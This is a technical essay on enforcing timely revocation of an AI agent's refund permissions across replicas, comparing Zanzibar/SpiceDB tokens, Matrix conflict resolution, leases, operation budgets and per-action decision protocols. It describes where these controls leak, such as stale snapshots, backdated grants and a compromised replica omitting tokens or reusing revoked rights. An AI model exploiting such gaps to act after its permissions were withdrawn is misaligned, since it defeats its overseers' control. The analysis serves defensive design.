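| Bob opens the document at | Text in the document | Local copy includes changes up to | Check without a zookie | Check with the zookie |
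|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Old | 09:59:54 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10:00:06 | New | 09:59:58 | Allowed | Refused, after fetching newer data |
| 10:00:13 | New | 10:00:05 | Refused | Refused, using the local copy |

The zookie changes the result only at 10:00:06, when the local copy is older than the new text. At 10:00:02, two seconds after losing access, Bob can still open the document even with the zookie. Zanzibar allows this by design because Bob could have read the same text before he lost access.

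If a check has no zookie, the server chooses the age of the snapshot. It tracks how often data of each age requires a slower read from outside its own zone, and uses the lowest age at which this rarely happens. If no age meets that standard, it may switch to older data. Servers also round the snapshot time up to a multiple of, say, one or ten seconds, so many checks share a snapshot and can reuse one another's results. Rounding up only makes the data newer, so the snapshot is still at least as recent as any zookie requires.

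### Speed and scale in 2019

Pang and colleagues reported that Zanzibar stored more than 2 trillion permission statements, copied to over 30 locations. In a sample week in December 2018, checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second and writes at 25,000. Because checks far outnumber writes, it makes sense to keep checks fast even if writes are slow.

The local copies receive replication messages every 8 seconds. A check whose zookie is more than 10 seconds old can therefore usually use local data, while a check with a newer zookie often needs data from another region. Checks with the older zookies were about a hundred times as common. The table gives response times for the same week.

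| Request | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, zookie more than 10 seconds old | 3 ms | 9 ms | 15 ms |
| Check, newer zookie | 3 ms | 60 ms | 76 ms |
| Write | 127 ms | 233 ms | 401 ms |

Half of the checks with newer zookies were as fast as the others. The slow ones probably had to reach the leader, since the five copies that vote on changes were all in the eastern and central United States. Google measured these times at its servers, so they don't include the caller's connection to Zanzibar.

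Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. This measure gave checks 5 seconds to succeed, or 15 seconds if they needed recent data, because Spanner could take up to 10 seconds to elect a new leader. A gateway that requires the newest permissions may occasionally have to wait that long.

Google Cloud's permission system, IAM, ran on top of Zanzibar in 2019. A write to Zanzibar takes a fraction of a second, but changes to IAM permissions may not take effect for minutes or hours. If IAM still uses Zanzibar in the same way, the delays must come from other parts of the system, such as services that keep their own copies of permissions or accept old snapshots.

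### SpiceDB's ZedTokens

Zanzibar is internal to Google, but the company AuthZed develops an open-source system based on it called SpiceDB. Its version of the zookie is the ZedToken, which SpiceDB returns after a permission check or a change. AuthZed's *Consistency* lists four levels that a caller can choose for each request:

- `minimize_latency`, the default for checks, uses a recent snapshot that is likely to be in the cache.
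- `at_least_as_fresh` uses data no older than the ZedToken sent with the request.
- `at_exact_snapshot` uses the data from exactly the ZedToken's point in time, and can fail if SpiceDB has since deleted that version.
- `fully_consistent` uses the newest data available when the call begins and bypasses the cache.

According to AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency*, the default consistency level can miss changes made in the last 5 seconds or so, though some settings lengthen this period. OpenFGA, another open-source permission system, also answers from its cache by default where it can, as its *Query Consistency Modes* explains.

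Old snapshots can also cause mistaken refusals. Moshenko notes that a new grant may take time to reach every server, and that a caller can avoid this by storing a new token with the content when somebody gains access. In the shop, a gateway using an old snapshot might refuse a $50 refund just after G2, and the agent would have to try again.

### Why a refund is different from a document

The zookie works only because reading the same text twice does no extra harm. AuthZed's *Consistency is the Key to Performance and Safety* (2024) contrasts this with deleting a document. If someone lost the right to delete it a few seconds ago, the deletion should fail even if the document hasn't changed. Refunds are similar, because a refund paid after the revocation is a new loss.

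Even if the order is stored with a ZedToken, a permission check can miss a later revocation. Suppose a customer placed order 88 on Monday, and the order's record has a token from that day. On Thursday at 10:00:02, R1 withdraws the agent's refund right without changing the order. Two seconds later, replica B requests a $400 refund, and the gateway sends Monday's token with its check. SpiceDB can use a snapshot from 09:59:59 on Thursday, before the withdrawal, because it is more recent than Monday's token. It would then allow the refund.

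A SpiceDB user described a similar case in the AuthZed community discussion *Yet another question about ZedTokens*. Bob could view the financial figures for an advertising offer because he had a role in the offer's campaign. Removing that role produced a new token for the campaign, but the offer kept its old one, and a check with the old token could still let Bob view the figures. According to the reply, a few more seconds of access would reveal nothing new, since Bob could already see the figures, but actions that make changes should generally use a fully consistent check when freshness matters.

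Zanzibar likewise always uses the latest snapshot when it checks permission to edit content. The shop's simplest solution is therefore to have the gateway make a fully consistent check before each refund. The SpiceDB user worried that such checks would overload a busy system, but three replicas that each handle one refund a minute would need only three checks a minute. If the delay were similar to Zanzibar's, it would also be negligible for an agent that spends seconds on each step.

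### Where the refund token could go

A token may still be worthwhile for an agent that makes thousands of calls, because the gateway can keep using cached answers as long as they are recent enough. The token must then be attached to something that changes when the agent's rights change, or that at least gets a new token often.

| Token attached to | Revocations it is sure to cover | Who forwards it |
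|---|---|---|
| The task | Those confirmed before the task began | The program that assigns tasks, to the gateway |
| The session | Those confirmed before the session's last token update | The program that stores the session, to the gateway |
| The revocation notice | The revocation in the notice and all earlier ones | The administrator's console, to every gateway |

A task token is easy to manage but doesn't reflect permission changes made during the task. If replica B starts work on a refund at 10:00:00 and requests payment at 10:00:30, its token doesn't cover R1. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that Zanzibar and its successors were designed for people using fixed resources and don't by themselves handle permissions that change during an agent's multistep work.

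The program that stores a session can keep the session's token newer by replacing it after each fully consistent check. However, updating the token in replica A's session does not update the one in replica B's.

The token is best sent with the revocation notice. When SpiceDB confirms R1, it returns a ZedToken to the console, which sends the token to all three gateways. Each gateway then includes it in every refund check, much as it could send a minimum log position to a Raft server. Once a gateway has the token, SpiceDB can't use a snapshot that predates R1 to approve that gateway's refund checks, no matter which replica requests the refund or when its task began.

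Two notices could reach a gateway in the wrong order. A ZedToken is opaque, so the gateway can't compare two tokens to find the newer one. The console could send the permission log's entry number with each token so that the gateway keeps the token with the higher number. Without these numbers, the gateway could run a check with each token and admit the refund only if both checks succeed.

The agent replica shouldn't be responsible for forwarding the token. AuthZed suggests that a web application can give the token to the user's client program, which returns it with later requests. That works when users want to see a change they have just made. But an attacker who controls a replica could omit the token or send an old one, and a faulty replica could lose it.

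With `at_least_as_fresh`, an old token does no more harm than a missing one, because it only sets a minimum for how recent the data must be. But if the gateway accepted the replica's token and used it with `at_exact_snapshot`, the replica could bring back a revoked permission by choosing a snapshot from before R1, for as long as SpiceDB kept that version of the data. The gateway itself should therefore store the token and never let the agent choose the snapshot.

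### When the token is missing

A check without a token is still valid, so no error appears if a program drops the token. SpiceDB then uses its default consistency level and may miss R1 for about 5 seconds. A replica that sends one refund a minute has roughly an 8% chance of sending one in that time. A replica that makes 5 calls a second could send 25 refunds, worth $12,500 at $500 each.

The gateway can fail closed by refusing any refund check that has no token. This catches a token lost inside the gateway's own software. It doesn't catch a notice that never arrived, because the gateway then keeps sending the token from an earlier revocation, and SpiceDB can again use a snapshot from before R1.

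A network partition can extend the 5 seconds. If the gateway in Asia already has R1's token, a local server with older data can't give it a valid answer, and the gateway should refuse the refund. If the connection failed before the token arrived, the gateway could keep approving refunds for as long as the local server answered from its old copy. A gateway that required fully consistent checks would instead refuse any refund it couldn't check.

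### Proposals for agents

Several agent designs from 2026 refer to Zanzibar. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes storing each agent's basic rights in Zanzibar-style systems and deciding at run time what an agent may do on someone else's behalf. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats Zanzibar as an important precedent for consistency, not as something to replace.

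*Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) suggests that Zanzibar's approach could inform a future deployment but does not claim that its own prototypes provide the same consistency. It also points out that a system may check a permission, release the action later and produce the effect later still. SpiceDB's strictest consistency level does not close the gap between the check and the effect, because it ignores changes written after the call begins. A linearizable read from Raft has a similar limit.

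## Matrix, which settles conflicts without consensus

In Raft, PBFT and Zanzibar, a permission change takes effect only after a quorum of servers has agreed on its place in the order, so nobody on the smaller side of a partition can grant or revoke anything. In Matrix, an open messaging network that dates from 2014, any server can change permissions even when it can't reach any other server, and the servers resolve conflicting changes afterwards.

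Each Matrix user has an account on one server, as with email. Every server with a member in a chat room keeps its own copy of the room, including the rules on who may change it. *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief* (Jacob and Hartenstein, 2025) reports that the public network has more than 100 million users on more than 100,000 servers. Nobody controls all of these servers, and some may be malicious.

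### A graph instead of a numbered log

Matrix stores a room as a set of events, such as messages, removals and permission changes. When a server creates an event, it includes references to the latest events it has received. These references form a graph in causal order, and two events are concurrent if no chain of references leads from one to the other.

Each reference is a hash, a fingerprint computed from the earlier event and that event's own references, so altering an old event would change the hashes of all the events that build on it. If R1 refers to G1 and a server receives R1 first, it can't match the reference and asks the other servers for the missing event.

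Permissions are part of this replicated state. Each member has a number called a power level, and each kind of action requires a minimum level. Under *Room Version 12*, the rules that Matrix introduced in August 2025, members can remove only people with a lower level than their own, and can't raise anyone above their own level.

A Matrix room is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure whose copies accept changes independently and merge later. The merged result must be the same whatever order the changes arrive in. The effect of a grant and its revocation depends on which is applied first, so Matrix merges only the sets of events, which gives the same set in either order, and then computes an order from the merged set. Each server runs the same sorting procedure on the same events, so they all get the same order without voting.

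### How a server computes the order

The procedure is called state resolution, and a server runs it when a room's history has split into branches. In *Room Version 12*, it works roughly as follows:

1. The server compares the room's state on each branch and sets aside the entries that are the same on all of them.
2. From the disputed entries and the events they depend on, it picks out those that could take away someone's rights. These are removals, bans, and changes to power levels or to the rules for joining.
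3. It sorts these events. An event always follows the ones that gave its sender authority. Otherwise, the sender with the higher power level goes first, then the earlier timestamp, then the lower event ID.
4. Starting from an empty state, it applies the events in turn and skips any whose sender lacks the necessary right at that point.
5. It applies the remaining disputed changes, such as a new room name, under the permissions from step 4. It then restores the undisputed entries.

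Lamport's 1978 method also sorts events into a total order, but each machine waits to hear from all the others before it acts. A Matrix server acts immediately on the events it has. A late event can therefore belong in the middle of the order, and the server may have to undo changes it has already applied.

### A removal and a grant during a partition

Suppose Alice is an administrator at level 100, Bob is a moderator at level 50, and Carol and Dave are ordinary members at level 0. In this room, anyone at level 50 can change power levels. A partition separates Alice's server from Bob's. At 10:00 Bob raises Carol to level 50, and Carol uses her new rights to remove Dave. At 10:05 Alice, whose server has received none of this, removes Bob.

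When the connection returns, the servers exchange their events. Alice's removal of Bob and Bob's grant to Carol are concurrent. Alice has the higher level, so her removal goes first, although Bob acted five minutes earlier. Both servers then skip Bob's grant because he is no longer a member. They also skip Carol's removal of Dave, because without the grant she is still at level 0.

| | Alice's server | Bob's server |
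|---|---|---|
| During the partition | Bob removed, Carol at level 0, Dave a member | Bob a moderator, Carol at level 50, Dave removed |
| After the merge | Bob removed, Carol at level 0, Dave a member | Bob removed, Carol at level 0, Dave a member |

If Alice's server had received the grant before she removed Bob, Carol would instead stay a moderator at level 50. The removal would then follow the grant in the graph, and removing Bob doesn't withdraw rights he has already given to others. Alice may not know whether her server had received the grant, so she should check Carol's level after the merge.

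### Backdated events

Bob can also cheat. Even without a partition, his server could receive his removal and then create a grant to Carol that refers only to events from before the removal. Alice's server can't distinguish this backdated grant from an honest one that the network delayed.

Jacob and Hartenstein describe a similar attack on a health record shared by a patient, a doctor and an insurer. The patient withdraws the insurer's right to write to the record. The insurer sends a change that refers to the withdrawal, and the others reject it. The insurer then sends a change that refers only to older events. The others have to store this one, because the insurer had the right to make it at that point in the graph, but they don't apply it, because their sorting rule puts the withdrawal first.

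Bob's grant fails in the same way, because Alice has the higher level. In the talk *Improving the security of the federation protocol*, Dougal (2025), one of the engineers who created Matrix, lists three permission checks that an event must pass. Two of them rely on the earlier events that the new event cites, and Bob can choose which ones to cite. The third uses the room's current state, so a server that has received Bob's removal can also catch his grant there. A tool gateway in such a design would need this third check too, because an agent replica could otherwise keep citing events from when it still had its refund right.

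Backdating is more dangerous between people of equal rank. Suppose Alice, at level 100, promotes Bob to the same level and later regrets it. The rules don't let her demote someone at her own level, but she can create an event that lowers her own level to 50 and attach it to a point before Bob's promotion. Alice sent both events at level 100, so servers apply the one with the earlier timestamp first, and Alice's server chooses the timestamp. Every server then skips Bob's promotion because it treats Alice as a level 50 member trying to promote someone to 100.

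This example is adapted from Dougal (2026), in *ERA*. Servers could detect the trick if the rules required each sender's events to form a single chain, because Alice's two events would break that chain. But discarding everything Alice sent would also discard Bob's promotion, as she wanted. Servers restored from a backup can also break the chain by accident.

The last tie-breaker, which favors the event with the lower hash, is no safer. Jacob and Hartenstein note that each small change to an event gives it about a 50% chance of having a lower hash than the average rival. An attacker who tries ten versions would fail only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰).

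robin.town's *The Magic of Distributed Access Control* (2024) defends Matrix's preference for higher power levels on the grounds that people trusted with more power are more likely to be honest. That is reasonable for ordinary disputes, but the rule also favours an attacker who has stolen an administrator's account.

A better sorting rule can't solve the problem when two administrators can remove each other. Dougal compares a case where A and B remove each other at the same moment with one where B receives A's removal and retaliates with a backdated one. The two graphs are identical, so any rule that makes A win the second case also makes A win the first, where B's claim is just as good. To tell the cases apart, the servers need information from outside the graph.

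### Security changes since 2025

*Project Hydra* (2025) describes the security review that led to *Room Version 12*. The review addressed a fault called a state reset, in which a room returned to an earlier state although nobody had revoked anything. People who had left reappeared as members, and access rules reverted. A malicious server could cause this deliberately, though the Matrix team knew of no such attack. The new procedure starts from an empty state and replays more of the disputed history, which fixed the most common resets. A similar fault in an agent permission system could restore an agent's right to issue refunds long after every server had applied the revocation.

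The review also addressed the power of a room's creator. Nobody's authority goes back further, so a creator could always win a conflict by backdating events, even after leaving the room or giving up administrator rights. The new rules make this power explicit by giving creators an infinite power level that nobody can lower, including other creators. A room can have several creators, named when it is created. If an attacker takes over a creator's account, the members can't revoke its power and have to move to a replacement room.

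Backdating by others remains a problem. In the abstract for the conference talk *Project Hydra (phase 2+3)*, Dougal (2026) says that improvements to address it are still in development.

In *ERA*, Dougal proposes adding an arbiter, a server that all sides trust. The arbiter regularly closes a batch by publishing references to the latest events it has received. The other servers sort events by batch first and apply the usual rules within each batch. If Bob's removal is in batch 5 and his backdated grant reaches the arbiter after that batch closes, the grant goes into batch 6 and comes after the removal, whatever events the grant refers to.

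If the arbiter fails, people can keep working, but new events don't become final. A dishonest arbiter could publish two conflicting batches, though its signatures on both would prove the fraud. It could also withhold an event, which would be harder to prove. The arbiter works like an ordering service, except that it fixes the order after changes have taken effect.

*GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) handles backdated writes without an arbiter. Each revocation refers to the events its author had received. Servers keep the writes among those events and discard every other write made under the revoked permission, whether its sender backdated it or the network delayed it. In the paper's example, a service engineer revokes a customer's access to an inspection record after someone steals the customer's tablet. Servers keep the update the engineer had already received and discard a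 later one. Honest people who were offline can therefore lose their work.

### What the servers can guarantee

Jacob and Hartenstein call this approach eventually consistent access control. A server decides, gives access and later reconciles its records with those of other servers, whereas conventional systems coordinate before they decide.

Each server makes two decisions about an event. It stores the event if the sender had permission according to the event's own past. That past can't change, so the decision is final, and Jacob and Hartenstein call it knowledge. The server applies the event only if the sender also had permission according to the sorted order of all events received so far. Jacob and Hartenstein call this decision a belief, because a revocation that arrives late can overturn it. The model could avoid such reversals if people could grant rights but not revoke them.

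The table compares this approach with servers that coordinate through a Byzantine consensus protocol such as PBFT.

| | With coordination | With later reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Depends on network delay | Doesn't depend on network delay |
| During a partition | Only a group with a quorum can decide | Every server can decide |
| Malicious servers tolerated | Fewer than a third | Any number, if honest servers can reach one another |
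| Position in the order | Final once agreed | Can change when late events arrive |

Tolerating any number of malicious servers means only that the honest ones end up with the same permissions, which may still be unfair. For example, Alice's backdated demotion produces the same unfair result on every honest server.

The model also can't enforce every rule. Servers can enforce a rule without coordinating only if merging records that each satisfy the rule always produces a record that satisfies it too. This is true of "never delete an event" but not of a maximum size for a set. If the online shop limited its total daily refunds to $1,000, replicas B and C could each approve $600 during a partition, and the total would be $1,200. A rule against refunding the same order twice would fail for the same reason.

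### A refund that a merge can't reverse

Suppose the shop uses this design, and a partition cuts off Asia just before the administrator issues R1. Half an hour later, replica C refunds $400 on order 88 and records the refund as an event. When the connection returns, the servers order R1 before the refund and skip the refund event. Their records then agree, but they leave out a refund that the customer has already received and still has.

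The merged state would also show no refund on order 88, so another replica with a valid permission might pay the customer again. The skipped event remains in the graph, but the shop's software would have to look for it. A safer design would record every completed payment as a fact that no revocation can cancel, and record separately whether the agent had permission to make it.

Jacob and Hartenstein reply to such objections that some settings can't wait for coordination. Airlines accept card payments during flights, and some cash machines pay out while offline, with overdrafts checked later. Many electronic door locks keep using old permissions during a network failure. Letting in someone whose access has ended may be a smaller risk than locking out the people who could repair the network. Jacob and Hartenstein present the model as a trade-off and don't claim it is better than coordination.

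Their examples work best when the possible loss is small and recoverable. A bank can pursue an identified customer for an overdraft, but a shop may never find a fraudster who received a refund. Losses can also grow much faster when an agent sends several refunds a second than when a person makes one withdrawal at a time.

### Which agent actions could use this design

The design suits changes that the servers can fully undo within their own data.

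| Agent's action | After a late revocation | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a shared draft | The servers restore the earlier text | Yes |
| Label a support ticket | The servers restore the old label | Yes, if the label triggers nothing else |
| Read customer records | The agent may already have copied them | No, if the records are confidential |
| Send an email or a refund | The recipient already has it | No |
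| Create a cloud API key | The key keeps working until someone deletes it at the provider | No |

Even an edit is reversible only until somebody acts on it. Suppose replica C lowers a product's price from $50 to $5 during the partition, after the administrator has revoked its right to change prices. The merge restores the $50 price, but it can't undo sales to customers who have already paid $5. The shop has to check which other programs and people use the data before treating an edit as reversible.

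The shop could also treat refunds and draft edits differently. Dougal suggests that sensitive operations wait until the arbiter has made them final, while others go ahead and risk a rollback. Replica C would record its intended refund as an event, and the gateway would pay only after the arbiter had closed the batch containing that event and the servers had found it authorised. The refund would then have a fixed place relative to R1, as an approved action does in LogAct. If a partition separated Asia from the arbiter, replica C could keep editing drafts, but its refunds would wait until the connection returned.

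## Leases and operation budgets against late revocations

A merge in a Matrix-style design can remove a refund from the record but can't recover the money. If a revocation may arrive late, the shop can limit how much a replica can do in the meantime. A lease ends the permission after a fixed time, and an operation budget ends it after a fixed number of actions. Both work even if the administrator's revocation never reaches the replica.

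### Leases and the clocks they depend on

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. While a workstation held a lease on a file, it could read its own copy without asking the server. Before changing the file, the server had to get every leaseholder's approval or wait for their leases to expire. A crashed or disconnected workstation could therefore delay a change only until its lease expired.

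In the shop, the gateways would hold leases on the agent's permissions. The ordering service commits R1, stops renewing leases under the old permission and notifies the three gateways. If the gateway in Asia doesn't confirm, the ordering service waits until that gateway's lease must have expired, and only then reports R1 as enforced everywhere.

Suppose the lease lasts 60 seconds and the gateway's clock may run up to 0.1% slow. When that clock has counted 60 seconds, the true time elapsed is up to

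60 / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 60.06 seconds

The ordering service must therefore wait about 60.06 seconds after the last renewal. If its own clock may run 0.1% fast, it must count 60.12 seconds. The opposite errors are harmless, because a fast gateway clock ends the lease early and a slow clock at the ordering service lengthens the wait. The two clocks don't have to show the same time of day. Gray and Cheriton point out that a known limit on drift is enough if the server states the lease as a duration.

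When the gateway starts counting matters more than the 0.06 seconds. If a renewal takes 3 seconds to arrive and the gateway counts from its arrival, the lease ends 3 seconds later at the gateway than at the ordering service. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's term by the message delay and an allowance for clock error. A gateway can also count from the moment it sent its request. This is safe however slow the reply is, because the ordering service can't have granted the lease before the request was sent.

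Three other faults can stretch the wait:

- **A paused gateway.** A gateway could check its lease at second 59, freeze for a minute and then send the refund. The payment service can catch this if the request carries the lease's expiry time and the payment service's clock is accurate.
- **An outdated renewal.** If a server answers renewal requests from a copy that is 5 seconds old, it can renew a lease 5 seconds after R1, and the wait grows to about 65 seconds.
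- **A restarted server.** It may have forgotten which leases it granted. Gray and Cheriton's server remembers only the longest term it has granted and allows no changes for that long after a restart.

Even after a correct wait, the payment service may still be processing a refund that the gateway admitted in the last second.

A short lease limits the harm from a late revocation but needs more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a holder that makes R requests a second and renews only when necessary sends 1/(1 + Rt) of the messages it would need to check every request, where t is the usable length of the lease. Their file system had 0.864 reads a second, so a 10-second lease cut this traffic to about 10%. Longer leases gained little, because the server's total traffic was already within 5% of what it would be with leases that never expired.

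For a replica that makes 5 calls a second, a 10-second lease would cut the traffic to 2%. At one refund a minute, even a 60-second lease would cut it only to 50%, so the shop might as well check every refund. Zhu and Wang add that expiry works only where a service checks the lease at every use. An API key that the agent created under the lease may still work after the lease expires.

### Credentials as cached memory

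Under a lease, the possible harm is proportional to the agent's speed, since an agent might make one refund or thousands of calls in 60 seconds. Parakhin compared leases with three alternatives in a simulation published in March 2026. Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity software, and the simulator's public page mentions a separate commercial implementation, so the favourable results deserve some scrutiny.

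Each processor core keeps copies of data from main memory, and when one core changes a value, the other cores' copies become stale. *Token Coherence* (2026), which applies cache coherence to files shared by agents, defines it as requiring that every read return the most recently written value and that writes to the same location happen one at a time. MESI, a standard hardware protocol for cache coherence, gives each copy one of four states, and Parakhin matches each of these to a state of a permission.

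| MESI state | Copy in a processor | Permission held by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | The only valid copy, newer than main memory | The agent may pass the permission on |
| Exclusive | The only cached copy, identical to main memory | One agent holds the permission |
| Shared | Other cores may have copies too | Several agents hold the permission |
| Invalid | The core must fetch the value again | Revoked |

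The analogy holds in that a revocation, like a write, has to reach every copy. But Gray and Cheriton had already noted that processor protocols rely on a dependable broadcast, whereas messages between machines can get lost. A replica under an attacker's control can also ignore an invalidation, which a processor core can't do. Parakhin claims only a "structural equivalence" and acknowledges that MESI has no expiry and no exhaustion after a number of uses. These two features limit the harm a late revocation can cause, and Parakhin takes them from designs for graphics processors.

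### Four strategies and one fast agent

With an operation budget, the authority issues a credential that is good for n operations. Once the agent has used them all, it has to ask for a new credential, and the authority refuses if it has revoked the permission. If the agent has used k operations when the revocation happens, it can perform at most n − k more. A rate limit, by contrast, slows the agent down but leaves the credential valid.

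The idea has precedents. Parakhin credits the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, with proposing credentials limited by execution count, and Santos-Grueiro cites earlier work by Bowers and colleagues on "consumable credentials".

The simulator measures time in ticks, which could stand for any fixed interval. In the main scenario, one agent updates sales records at a constant rate of v = 100 operations per tick, and the authority revokes its permission at tick 0. A message takes 5 ticks, periodic checks are 23 ticks apart, the lease lasts 60 ticks and the budget is 50 operations.

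| Strategy | When the agent stops | Bound on unauthorised operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | The revocation message arrives | v × network delay | 500 |
| Periodic check | Its next scheduled check fails | v × (network delay + check interval) | 2,400 |
| Lease | The lease expires | v × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Operation budget | The budget runs out and the authority refuses a new one | n | 50 |

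The lease allowed 120 times as many unauthorised operations as the budget. Each strategy gave the same result in all ten of its runs because nothing in this scenario is random.

### What the simulation assumes

The simulated agent stops after 60 ticks or 50 operations because it is programmed to, so the match between the bounds and the results shows that the program follows the formulas. Parakhin describes the match as proof that the bounds are exact, but it can't show whether real gateways would follow the formulas.

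One of the matches is also not exact. Parakhin predicts 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 for periodic checks, using a network delay of 1 tick. The scenario's settings list a delay of 5 ticks, which is the value used in the prediction for broadcast. With that delay, the bound is 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800. The result is within this bound but 400 below it.

The factor of 120 follows from the settings, since 100 × 60 / 50 = 120. With the same lease and budget, an agent slower than 50/60 ≈ 0.83 operations a tick would do less harm under the lease than under the budget. Parakhin's own guidance is also inconsistent with this result, since it assigns leases to bulk updates of customer records, the kind of work for which leases did worst in this scenario.

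The more serious omission is the time agents spend waiting for renewals. Parakhin puts the overhead of a 50-operation budget at 2%, assuming a nearby service renews it in one tick, but that figure is only the share of operations that trigger a renewal. An agent that runs 100 operations a tick uses up its budget in half a tick and then waits a full tick, so it averages 33 operations a tick. If the renewal had to cross the scenario's network, which takes 5 ticks each way, the average would fall to about 5.

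The agent could avoid the wait by requesting its next budget early. But each approval takes 5 ticks to arrive, so to keep working at full speed, the agent would need approvals for at least 500 operations in transit at all times. The authority can't recall approvals it has sent, so a revocation would leave 500 unauthorised operations, the same number as under broadcast. On a slow network, then, the budget's bound is tighter because it makes a fast agent stop and wait.

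Renewals would slow most agents only slightly. An agent that makes 5 calls a second and waits 0.1 seconds for each renewal works for 10 seconds between renewals, so it loses about 1% of its time.

### When the ranking changes

The banking scenario has ten slower agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. At tick 100 the authority revokes a payment permission that agents have passed down a chain three levels deep. In the anomaly scenario, an agent jumps to 12 operations a tick, and a program that scores its behaviour revokes its permissions automatically. The results are averages over ten runs.

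| Strategy | Banking: setting | Banking: result | Anomaly: setting | Anomaly: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 10-tick delay | 14.9 | 10-tick delay | 108.0 |
| Periodic check | Every 40 ticks | 35.3 | Every 10 ticks | 10.8 |
| Lease | 120 ticks | 29.9 | 3,000 ticks | 2,950.8 |
| Operation budget | 60 operations | 32.3 | 100 operations | 16.0 |

Broadcast did best in the banking scenario, and periodic checks did best in the anomaly scenario. Parakhin correctly concludes that no ranking holds in every scenario, but some of these results depend on when the revocation happened to occur.

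In the banking scenario, the old permission lasted 20 ticks after the revocation under the lease, which is consistent with 120-tick leases that began at the start of the run. The agents made about 1.5 unauthorised operations a tick. If the revocation had come just after the leases began, they could have made nearly 180, by far the worst result of the four. The budget's results varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.0, because several agents used up their separate budgets at different times.

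The lease was bound to do poorly in the anomaly scenario because it lasted 3,000 ticks and the run lasted only 300, so no lease could expire. With the 60-tick lease from the sales scenario, the agent could have made at most 12 × 60 = 720 unauthorised operations.

The figure for periodic checks is harder to accept, because the agent stopped an average of 1.9 ticks after the revocation even though a message takes 10 ticks to cross the network. This is possible only if the agent did nothing while it waited for each answer, or if the simulator delivered the answers faster than other messages. An agent that worked for 10 ticks and then waited 20 for an answer would be idle two-thirds of the time. Faster delivery could also explain the missing 4 ticks in the sales scenario.

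### The effect of many replicas

Parakhin's bound applies to each capability, meaning each permission held by one agent. If 100 replicas have separate budgets of 50, a revocation can leave

100 × 50 = 5,000

unauthorised operations, nearly as many as the single fast agent made under its lease. Leases grow in the same way, and 100 such agents on 60-tick leases could make 600,000. The simulations used at most ten agents, so they didn't test this.

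Dividing one budget of 50 operations among the replicas keeps the total down. Three replicas could have 16 operations each, for a total of 48, but each would have to renew about three times as often as it would with its own budget of 50. An idle replica would also hold operations that a busy one needs. With 100 replicas, there wouldn't be enough for even one operation each.

A shared counter avoids this waste. Zhou and Zhang give the example of two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy one item, although the whole task allows only one. To prevent a second purchase, the counter has to check the remaining quantity and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. Every operation must then wait for the counter's response. This brings back the coordination that separate budgets were meant to avoid, and a replica cut off by a partition has to halt.

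The gateway should count the operations. In Parakhin's simulator, the agent's own runtime keeps the count, so an attacker who stole the credential could avoid the count by using it elsewhere. Even gateways can allow too many operations if they don't share a record. Someone who presented one 50-operation credential to all three of the shop's gateways could make 150 calls.

### Slow agents and costly operations

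A budget has no time limit of its own. A replica that makes two refunds a day would take 25 days to use up 50, and a revocation might have no effect on it until then. A budget therefore needs an expiry date as well. With N replicas, each with a budget of n and a lease of length T, the bound is

N × min(n, v × T)

where v is now the speed of each replica. The table applies it to one replica with a 60-second lease and a budget of 50.

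| Speed of the replica | Lease alone | Budget alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refund a minute | 1 | 50, over 50 minutes | 1 |
| 5 calls a second | 300 | 50, over 10 seconds | 50 |
| 100 calls a second | 6,000 | 50, over half a second | 50 |

Parakhin recommends that agents performing more than about 10 operations a second not hold credentials limited only by time. The table supports this, but a credential limited only by number of operations would be a poor choice for the shop's replicas, which issue one refund a minute.

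The bound also limits the number of operations, not the harm they do. Fifty lookups of a delivery date cost the shop almost nothing, while fifty refunds of $500 cost $25,000. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the budget, and that an agent keeps what it has already read. A budget in dollars fits refunds better. If the credential covers $1,000 in total, the agent can make two $500 refunds or twenty of $50. A dollar budget doesn't help with actions that have no obvious price, such as deleting a customer database, which takes only one operation.

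### Checking every action

An operation budget of one would make the gateway ask before every action. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, proposes a standard way to do this. The August 2026 document is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. A refund would go through four steps:

1. The gateway sends the exact action, including the recipient and the amount, to a decision service.
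2. The service checks an emergency stop first, then the policy and any budgets. If it approves, it reserves the money, saves a record of the decision and returns a permit.
3. The gateway carries out the refund.
4. The gateway reports the outcome once, even if it failed or is unknown.

The permit can carry a deadline. If R1 arrives after step 2, the gateway can still make the refund until the deadline passes, so the number of outstanding permits limits the harm. With three replicas that each handle one refund at a time, at most three refunds can still go through.

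The decision service can run on several servers, but Saha requires them to behave as one for budgets, reservations, approvals and the emergency stop. Two servers therefore can't both approve $600 from a $1,000 daily budget, as replicas B and C could in the Matrix-style design. The draft's list doesn't include the policy itself, but if the shop records R1 as a policy change, it should make the servers behave as one for that change too. Otherwise, one server could keep approving refunds after another had started refusing them.

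The draft doesn't safely handle a gateway crash between steps 3 and 4. Once the deadline has passed without a report, Saha requires the service to return the reserved money to the budget, so that unused permits don't block legitimate work. If the customer already has the refund, the agent can then spend the same $400 again. It is safer to follow Zhou and Zhang's advice and treat the amount as possibly spent until the payment service confirms the outcome.

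The checks are fast on a single host, where Saha's reference software took about 0.49 milliseconds for a decision and a report, and handled roughly 1,940 to 2,840 such pairs a second. Those figures exclude the time several servers would need to agree. Human approval could take far longer. According to the draft's summary, an irreversible action is never carried out autonomously, and a refund is hard to call reversible when recovering it depends on the customer. Taken literally, that rule would require human approval for every refund, though the detailed rules also allow some actions to run automatically within a budget.

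If the gateway can't reach the decision service, Saha recommends that it fail closed. It can instead continue with a stored list of actions, such as delivery queries, that are read-only or reversible and need no budget or approval. The draft also permits failing open, but never as the default.

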